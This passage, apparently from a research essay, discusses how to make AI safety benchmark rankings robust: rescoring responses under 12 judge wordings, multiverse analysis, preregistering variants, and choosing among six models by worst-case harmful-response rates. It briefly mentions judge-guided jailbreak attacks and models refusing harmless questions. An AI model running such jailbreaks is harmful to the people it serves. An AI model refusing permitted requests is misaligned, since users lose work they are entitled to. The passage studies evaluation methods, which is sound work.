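One objection is that testing robustness takes more work. Scoring the six models with 12 wordings took almost 29,000 judgments instead of 2,400, though it required no new responses from the models. A full grid grows quickly, since four settings with three options each make 81 combinations. Changing one setting at a time would take only nine runs, but it would miss cases in which two settings matter only in combination. Short and colleagues describe ways to run a sample of the combinations and estimate the rest from it.

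Rescoring isn't always enough. Jailbreaks that use the judge to decide when to stop require new conversations, and comparing close variants of a sparse autoencoder requires several training runs of each. A benchmark can reasonably test fewer options in these cases, as long as its report lists the choices left untested. Steegen et al. argue that researchers should show the effect of an arbitrary choice even if it is the only one.

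People could also pad the set with unreasonable variants, and the effect depends on the report's format. If the report uses a partial order that ranks one method above another only when every variant agrees, adding a variant can remove a conclusion but never create one. A developer can't make a lead look more robust this way, but a rival could make a real lead look disputed by adding one bad metric. Reporting the share of variants that favour each method is easier to manipulate, because ten near-copies of a favourable wording can make a split result look like a large majority. Publishing every result helps with both problems, since readers can drop the variants they consider unreasonable and recalculate.

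Leaving variants out is harder to detect. Kimi scores as more harmful than Sonnet under only one of the 12 wordings, so a researcher who omitted that wording could report that Kimi is safer under every wording. Registering the list of variants before seeing any scores makes such an omission much harder, and *The Systematic Multiverse Analysis Registration Tool for defining multiverse analyses* describes software for this. Steegen et al. point out that registering a single analysis wouldn't be enough, because readers still wouldn't see the results of the alternatives.

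A registered list can still be biased. *Crowdsourcing multiverse analyses* (2025) notes that researchers can selectively add or omit analyses, and proposes asking a wider group to suggest them. A safety benchmark could ask the developers of each competing method to nominate one scoring configuration, then remove any that fail a validation test. Developers would presumably nominate configurations that favour their own methods, so a lead that held under all the remaining configurations would be hard to dismiss.

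Finally, many users need one answer. A firm may have to choose a single model even when the benchmark gives only a partial order, and it may have no time to study 12 sets of results. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) recommends treating rankings as inputs to a decision rather than final verdicts on performance. For a firm choosing among the six models, the ranks that allow for chance give a shortlist of MiniMax M2, GPT-4.1 and Kimi. The firm could then choose by price, or by how often each refuses harmless questions.

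If the firm cares only about harmful responses, it can pick the model with the lowest worst-case rate. That is MiniMax M2, whose rate never exceeds 4.2%, though GPT-4.1 is close at 5.2%. By the same rule, the firm would choose Sonnet (21.9%) over GLM-5 (26.6%), even though which of the two is safer depends on the wording. The rule is also a choice, but the firm can make it openly and according to its own needs. It can't do that if the benchmark publishes only a league table.
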